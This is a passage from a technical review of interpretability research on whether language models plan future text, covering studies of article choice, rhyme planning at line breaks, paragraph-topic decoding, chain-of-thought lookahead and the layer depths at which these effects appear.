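Among language models that generate text, only the probes for incoherent events suggest a peak above the middle layers, but the type of content may not be the reason. Gurnee and Tegmark probed each place at its own name, while detecting incoherence requires information from several sentences earlier. The filler-text test showed that this distance alone can move the best layer deeper.

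Another reason for caution is that the residual stream can copy a place or a date into the upper layers, where it stays readable even if none of those layers uses it. In the Othello model, the probes for "mine" and "yours" point in similar directions in different layers, which suggests that the layers improve one shared representation of the board. The story studies didn't compare probe directions across layers, so their results don't show whether the layers improve a representation or only copy it. Low probe accuracy in the upper layers can also be misleading, as it was for a partner's expertise in the conversations about research planning.

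The architecture also makes the deepest layers poorly suited to keeping a running account of a story. Later tokens have access to little or nothing of what those layers compute, so the model would have to rebuild the account at every token. Many more layers at later positions can use the information that early and middle layers store at each position, which is consistent with how the language models look up objects and beliefs.

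## Planning for text not yet written

To look up the contents of a box or a character's belief, a model only has to find information already in the text. To write a rhyme, it may need information about a word it hasn't written yet. If the deepest layers specialised in this kind of planning, probes for the current task could miss it. But a plan also has to influence later tokens, and the deeper layers have little effect on those.

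### What counts as a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for latent planning. The first, forward planning, is that the model has a representation that causes it to write a particular word or concept later than the next token. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to that word or concept.

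Take the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an accountant". A probe might predict "accountant" from the hidden state at "is", before the model has written "an", even if the model isn't planning. The state contains information about financial records, and the probe may have learned during its own training to connect that with accountants. Even if the model represents the word "accountant", it may choose the article in some other way, for instance by always writing the more common "a". A better test is to remove the representation. If the model was planning, it should become less likely to write "accountant" and also less likely to write "an" before it.

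Forward planning can occur without backward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the model hasn't adapted its wording to the goal. Successfully predicting future tokens with a probe is even weaker evidence of planning. If a model only ever wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, although the task requires no planning.

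*Before the Choice* (2026) gives three reasons why possible next steps might be readable from a hidden state. The state may encode relations that determine those steps, the model may have computed their consequences, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct them. For example, an Othello model can represent the current board without representing the positions that other moves would produce.

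### Upcoming paragraphs and story events

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried in two ways to reconstruct a paragraph from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's hidden states at the paragraph break before it. One method copies the states from every layer into an otherwise empty prompt and lets the model continue from there. The other trains a linear map from the states to a vector that a separate model can turn into text.

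They scored each reconstruction by its similarity to the real paragraph. An empty prompt gave 0.20, and a fresh continuation from the full preceding text gave 0.82. The copied states scored 0.43 and the trained map 0.55, compared with 0.50 when the model saw only the first five tokens of the real paragraph. The trained map matched the general subject in 76% of cases, compared with 43% for the copied states. The copied states were better at recovering details, though they gave a moderately detailed match only 15% of the time.

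Most of this success could come from encoding the topic of the whole text. In an article on pumpkin soup, the paragraph after a break is probably also about pumpkin soup, so a state that encodes only this topic would do much better than an empty prompt. When the researchers tried to decode an outline of the entire answer from the end of the prompt, they recovered the subject fairly often but few details.

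One experiment tested which layers influence the topic of the next paragraph. The prompt asked for a paragraph about cleaning a house, followed by one about either kidney disease or monster trucks. At the paragraph break, the experiment combined lower-layer states from one version of the prompt with upper-layer states from the other. In the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B, layers 25 to 35 (relative depth 0.60 to 0.83) had the largest effect, and layers below 25 had little.

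The experiment used a single pair of prompts, and the prompt had already named both topics, so the model only had to retrieve the second one when the first paragraph ended. Each upper-layer state also includes everything the lower layers have added, so the experiment shows in which layers the following tokens pick up the topic, but the topic may have entered the residual stream earlier.

In 20 other pairs of topics, the similarity between the second topic and the text generated from the copied states was 0.12 when the states came from just before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the model mostly focuses on the paragraph it is writing. However, a state from the middle of a paragraph will lead the model to continue that paragraph, so this method could easily miss a plan for the next one.

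Comparison with the preceding text helps distinguish a plan from an ordinary prediction. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, made this comparison on 2,000 stories by four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. Another model marked 23,355 important events and labeled each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the story's world. Probes at the end of one event predicted the types of at least the next four events better than predictions based only on how often each type occurred overall.

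The researchers also trained predictors on embeddings of the story up to the same point. The hidden-state probes beat both of the main text-based predictors only for the next event, by 0.04 to 0.09 in average precision. This score is highest when all the true cases rank first. For later events, the probes had no reliable advantage, so the models may not have stored any plan beyond what the story so far suggested.

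In OLMo-3.1-32B, adding and subtracting the probe's direction for social events had opposite effects on the share of such events in new stories. This worked only at high strengths and lowered the quality of some stories. It had no comparable effect in Gemma-4-31B, although the probes for that model were the most accurate. Jung and colleagues intervened at every token the model wrote, so the OLMo result shows that the direction influences the plot, but not that the model had planned an event in advance.

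### How far ahead a chain of thought is readable

In February 2026, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, introduced Tele-Lens, a trained version of the logit lens that predicts tokens further ahead, the final answer or the length of the reasoning. For a token $\delta$ places ahead, it computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_U\,B\,\mathrm{GeLU}\big(A(h_l + e_\delta)\big)\Big)$$

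where the vector $e_\delta$ indicates how far ahead to predict, $A$ compresses the state to 256 numbers, GeLU is a simple nonlinear function and $B$ expands the result again. Training adjusts these parts but leaves the output matrix $W_U$ unchanged. To predict the final answer, the lens leaves out $e_\delta$.

They applied it to 12 tasks in Qwen3-32B and in a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning. The final answer was most readable between the middle and the last layer, so they focused on layer 48 of 64 in the larger model and layer 21 of 28 in the smaller one, both three-quarters of the way through.

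On tasks that need exact steps, the lens could read the answer only when the model had almost finished. One such task, Parity, asks whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The models wrote out a count as they went through the list. After the next-to-last digit, the lens scored 0.51 in both models, which is chance level. After the last digit, it scored 0.97 in the smaller model and 0.94 in the larger one. The whole list was in the prompt from the start, but the lens showed no sign that either model had worked out the result before finishing the count.

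On easier common-sense or general-knowledge questions, the lens could sometimes predict the answer within the first few tokens. These early predictions were less accurate than the model's answers without a chain of thought, so they look more like a first guess than the result of a hidden line of reasoning. They can still help decide when to skip the chain of thought. When the lens was confident within the first five tokens, Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B answer immediately. The model skipped the chain on 16.2% of the common-sense questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions and none of the Parity problems, and its average accuracy over all tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

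The wording of the reasoning was readable even less far ahead. In the smaller model, the lens's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time only for the next two tokens. Accuracy then declined, except on tasks like Parity, where the model writes in a regular pattern. This test used the last layer, which mainly prepares the next token, but Ma and Rui got a similar result at every layer of three other models in *Where's the Plan?* (2026). On ordinary text, their linear probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency.

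The length of the reasoning was also hard to predict, except on tasks where it grows with the length of the input. The states may still contain information about other possible continuations, even though they predict exact wording only a short way ahead. *Before the Choice* reports that, in several tasks, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found information about correct continuations that the model didn't write. Neither finding shows whether the model relies on this information. Testing that requires an intervention.

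### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen intervened on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used transcoders, which are separate networks trained to reproduce a feed-forward block's output using only a few active features. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the word "is" and either promoted the planned word or responded strongly to texts containing it.

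Only the 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest models always wrote "a", and the 4B and 8B models were in between. Failing to find the answer only partly explains the smaller models' errors. In a similar task, some of them computed that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

Removing the planning features made "an" less likely when the model had been right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely when the model had been wrong, including in the 4B and 8B models. Boosting random features didn't have this effect. Removing or boosting the planning features made little difference when the correct article was "a", probably because the models write "a" by default. The mid-sized models had far fewer planning features active when they failed than when they succeeded.

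Hanna and Ameisen tested whether an "accountant" feature promotes "an" just because its vector happens to point partly in that token's direction. They changed the planning features again while holding all other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the planning features now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore pass through other features, including some that promote the right article. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but this is less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where they found similar planning. These experiments satisfy both of their conditions, but the planned word is only two tokens away.

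Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found the same kind of effect in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a simpler method. They averaged the hidden states at the end of questions with one answer, such as "elephant", and of questions with another, such as "whale". They then added a multiple of the difference to a single token near the end of a new question:

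$$s = 1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{whale}} - \bar h_{\text{elephant}})$$

This steering made the models more likely to name a whale and to write "a" instead of "an". The shift in articles occurred in all 23 models. But when a question strongly suggested the original animal, the steered models named the new animal much less often than unsteered models did when the question was about that animal.

Researchers tested on Gemma-3-27B whether this steering changes only the small word before the answer. In one question, there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, and the answer begins "Now there". Steering from "3" towards "1" made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and then "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have changed the planned number as well as the verb. However, this question was unusually responsive to steering, which produced the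 target number in at most 9% of cases across the whole test set.

### Rhymes several words ahead

Researchers can use rhyming verse to test planning over a longer distance. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed too. They also injected a feature for a chosen word in 25 other poems, and the line ended in that word 70% of the time.

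This is strong evidence of both forward and backward planning in some poems, but the model may not usually write verse this way. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, notes that Lindsey and colleagues found planning features in only about half the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. We know the token position of the plan but not its relative depth, because the architecture of Claude 3.5 Haiku isn't public.

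Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning when they had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. Its features suggest that it starts the second line with little preparation. Near the end of the line, other features signal that a rhyme is due, and attention then retrieves the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. This resembles how models look up the contents of a box when a question requires it.

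To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for another sound. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the new line and the original, then had the model complete each while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme equally often with either line, so the new line did not prepare for it any better than the original did.

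They did find some planning over short phrases. In simple children's stories, boosting a feature for a word like "night" sometimes made the larger models write a whole phrase that fits it, such as "in the night".

Maar and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion about couplets, using a different test. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. In every model, the new word fit the original rhyme more often than expected by chance, although the first line's rhyme word was no longer in the input. When they had steered the original couplet towards another rhyme, the filled-in word matched that rhyme at a similar rate.

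These results may be compatible. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it completed the lines, which could hide small differences between them. Maar and colleagues' test can succeed even if only the last few words prepare for the rhyme. One of their steered lines ends in "sun and rain", where "sun and" is enough to suggest "rain". In Gemma-2-9B, they also found that two attention heads carrying rhyme information mostly affected the output near the end of the line. Models may often plan the last phrase without planning the whole line.

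The position of the intervention also matters. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, but this may only change the model's record of the word it has to rhyme with, much like editing the prompt. Any model that can rhyme would then adjust its next line, whether or not it had planned one. The line break is a better place to look for a plan because it isn't the rhyming word. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

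Even in these two models, the line break seems to carry information about a sound more than about a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer the ending from "light" to "night", or the reverse, they changed the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B.

### A handoff at the line break

Ma and Rui tested the line break in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They generated 1,200 couplets, had each model write its own second lines, and trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from hidden states at several positions. The rhyming word came, on average, about eight tokens after the line break.

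In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break predicted the rhyme much better than probes at the first few tokens of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

They then used activation patching to test whether the models rely on this information. Each test used two versions of a first line with different last words:

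- doom and dread
- bliss and joy
- dark and night
- grief and pain
- fright and fear

They copied the hidden state at the last word or the line break from one version into the other, one layer at a time, and sampled 20 continuations per pair. A patch succeeded if it made the second line rhyme with the last word of the version it came from. For example, after "She felt a sudden sense of fright", a patch from the "fear" version led to "and hoped that someone would appear".

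In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word changed the rhyme, but patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer, although a probe can read the rhyme there. These models seem to take the rhyme from the rhyming word itself as they write.

Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, behaved differently. Patching the last word worked in the lower layers but became much less effective around layer 30. Patching the line break began to work at about the same layer and peaked at layer 33, where 63% of continuations took the other rhyme. Ma and Rui call this a handoff because control over the rhyme moves from the word to the line break.

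The 95% confidence interval for that 63% runs from 48% to 78%, and rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. With only five pairs, the interval is a rough estimate, and picking the best layer may have raised the 63% slightly. That the handoff exists is more certain than its size. Patching every layer at the line break gave 67% in Gemma-3-27B and at most 7% in the other models. A separate steering experiment with much more data also showed the handoff, with success rates of 85% to 95% at the line break from layer 30 to layer 40.

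To find out how the rhyme reaches the line break, Ma and Rui looked for attention heads that read from the last word. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, and patching the three that attended most to the last word had almost none. But patching the top five together, three in layer 28 and two in layer 30, changed the rhyme in 46% of cases. When they isolated the route from the last word through these heads to the line break, the rhyme changed in 57% of cases, which is 90% of the effect of patching the full hidden state. Patching random heads or the feed-forward blocks had no effect. The 90% estimate is also uncertain because it comes from the same five pairs.

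Gemma-3-27B can use either the last word or the line break to produce a rhyme. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to one of these positions, the model still rhymed well. It failed only when they blocked both.

The handoff shows that the state at the line break influences a later word, but it's weaker evidence of backward planning. Ma and Rui scored only the final rhyme, and their prompts supplied the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". The five heads could be copying the sound the model has to match before it has chosen a word. Maar and colleagues found that steering also affects the words before the rhyme, so some backward planning is likely, though the model probably doesn't compose the complete line in advance.

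### Model size and training

Small models show little sign of using the line break to plan a rhyme. Jacopin tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using features like those from the Claude study. Injecting a word at the line break made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples but left the rhyme unchanged. A further test didn't depend on these features. Replacing the full state at the line break in every layer produced the other rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin takes this as limiting where the Claude result applies, not as refuting it.

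Larger models do better on most of the tests. They choose articles more accurately, they respond more strongly to steering, and their rhymes are easier to read at the line break. But size alone doesn't explain the handoff. Llama-3.1-70B doesn't have it, while the much smaller Gemma-2-9B responds to steering at the line break.

Training may be part of the explanation. Hanna and Ameisen point out that in ordinary pretraining, a model that fails to predict "an" still receives the correct "an" from the text before it has to predict "accountant", so it never has to continue from its own poorly planned text. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output might create more pressure to plan. In Maar and colleagues' experiments, instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on planning than their base versions, which also suggests that later training matters. The open models in these rhyme and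 article experiments are much less capable than today's strongest systems, which may plan further ahead.

### The depth of planning sites

The table converts the reported layers to relative depth. It separates the places where information arrives from those where a probe or a later token can read it, because the two can differ.

| Finding | Model | Layers | Relative depth | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
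| Attention brings the rhyme to the line break | Gemma-3-27B | 28 and 30 of 62 | 0.45–0.48 | Ma and Rui |
| Control moves to the line break | Gemma-3-27B | About 30 of 62 | 0.48 | Ma and Rui |
| A rhyme feature is active at the line break | Gemma-2-9B | 20 of 42 | 0.48 | Maar and colleagues |
| Patching the line break has its largest effect | Gemma-3-27B | 33 of 62 | 0.53 | Ma and Rui |
| Steering at the line break changes the next line | Gemma-2-9B | 27 of 42 | 0.64 | Maar and colleagues |
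| Later tokens read the rhyme | Gemma-2-9B | 30–31 of 42 | 0.71–0.74 | Maar and colleagues |
| Copied states set the next paragraph's topic | Gemma-2-9B | 25–35 of 42 | 0.60–0.83 | Pochinkov and colleagues |
| The final answer is readable | Qwen3-32B | 48 of 64 | 0.75 | Xu and colleagues |
| The final answer is readable | Trained Qwen2.5-7B | 21 of 28 | 0.75 | Xu and colleagues |

In the layer-skipping experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, later tokens depended little on the upper half of the layers. If the same is true when a model writes verse, any plan that later words rely on must be in the residual stream by about the middle of the network.

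The rhyme results fit this prediction. In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme reaches the line break just before the midpoint of the model's layers. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found a feature in layer 20 that responds to words rhyming with "night". It is also active at the line break after such a word, but not at the end of the couplet, where the model no longer needs a rhyme. Steering with this feature and a similar one from the same layer for another rhyme produced the intended rhyme in 832 of 1,000 lines. Steering at the line break doesn't work in Llama 3.1 8B, and a similar feature in that model showed no special activity there.

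The deeper sites don't necessarily contradict the prediction. In Gemma-2-9B, the rhyme is present at the line break by layer 20, but the two attention heads that use it while writing the second line are in layers 30 and 31. The residual stream can carry the rhyme unchanged up to those layers, so skipping a layer in between would leave it in place, while replacing the whole state would remove it. This could also explain why Pochinkov and colleagues found the strongest effect on the next paragraph in layers above the midpoint. The final answers that Xu and colleagues read at a relative depth of 0.75 are even weaker evidence against the prediction, because nothing shows that later tokens use those states.

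The support is still indirect. The skipping experiments used mostly Llama, Qwen and OLMo models and a few maths problems, while the evidence for a plan at the line break comes from two Gemma models writing couplets. The midpoint also isn't a fixed limit, because information moves between positions after it in Qwen 3 32B. A direct test would run Gemma-3-27B normally up to layer 33 at the line break, skip every higher layer at that position, and check whether the second line still rhymes and leads up to the rhyme. If it does, the plan doesn't need the upper layers at the line break, though the upper layers at each new token may still determine how the model carries it out.
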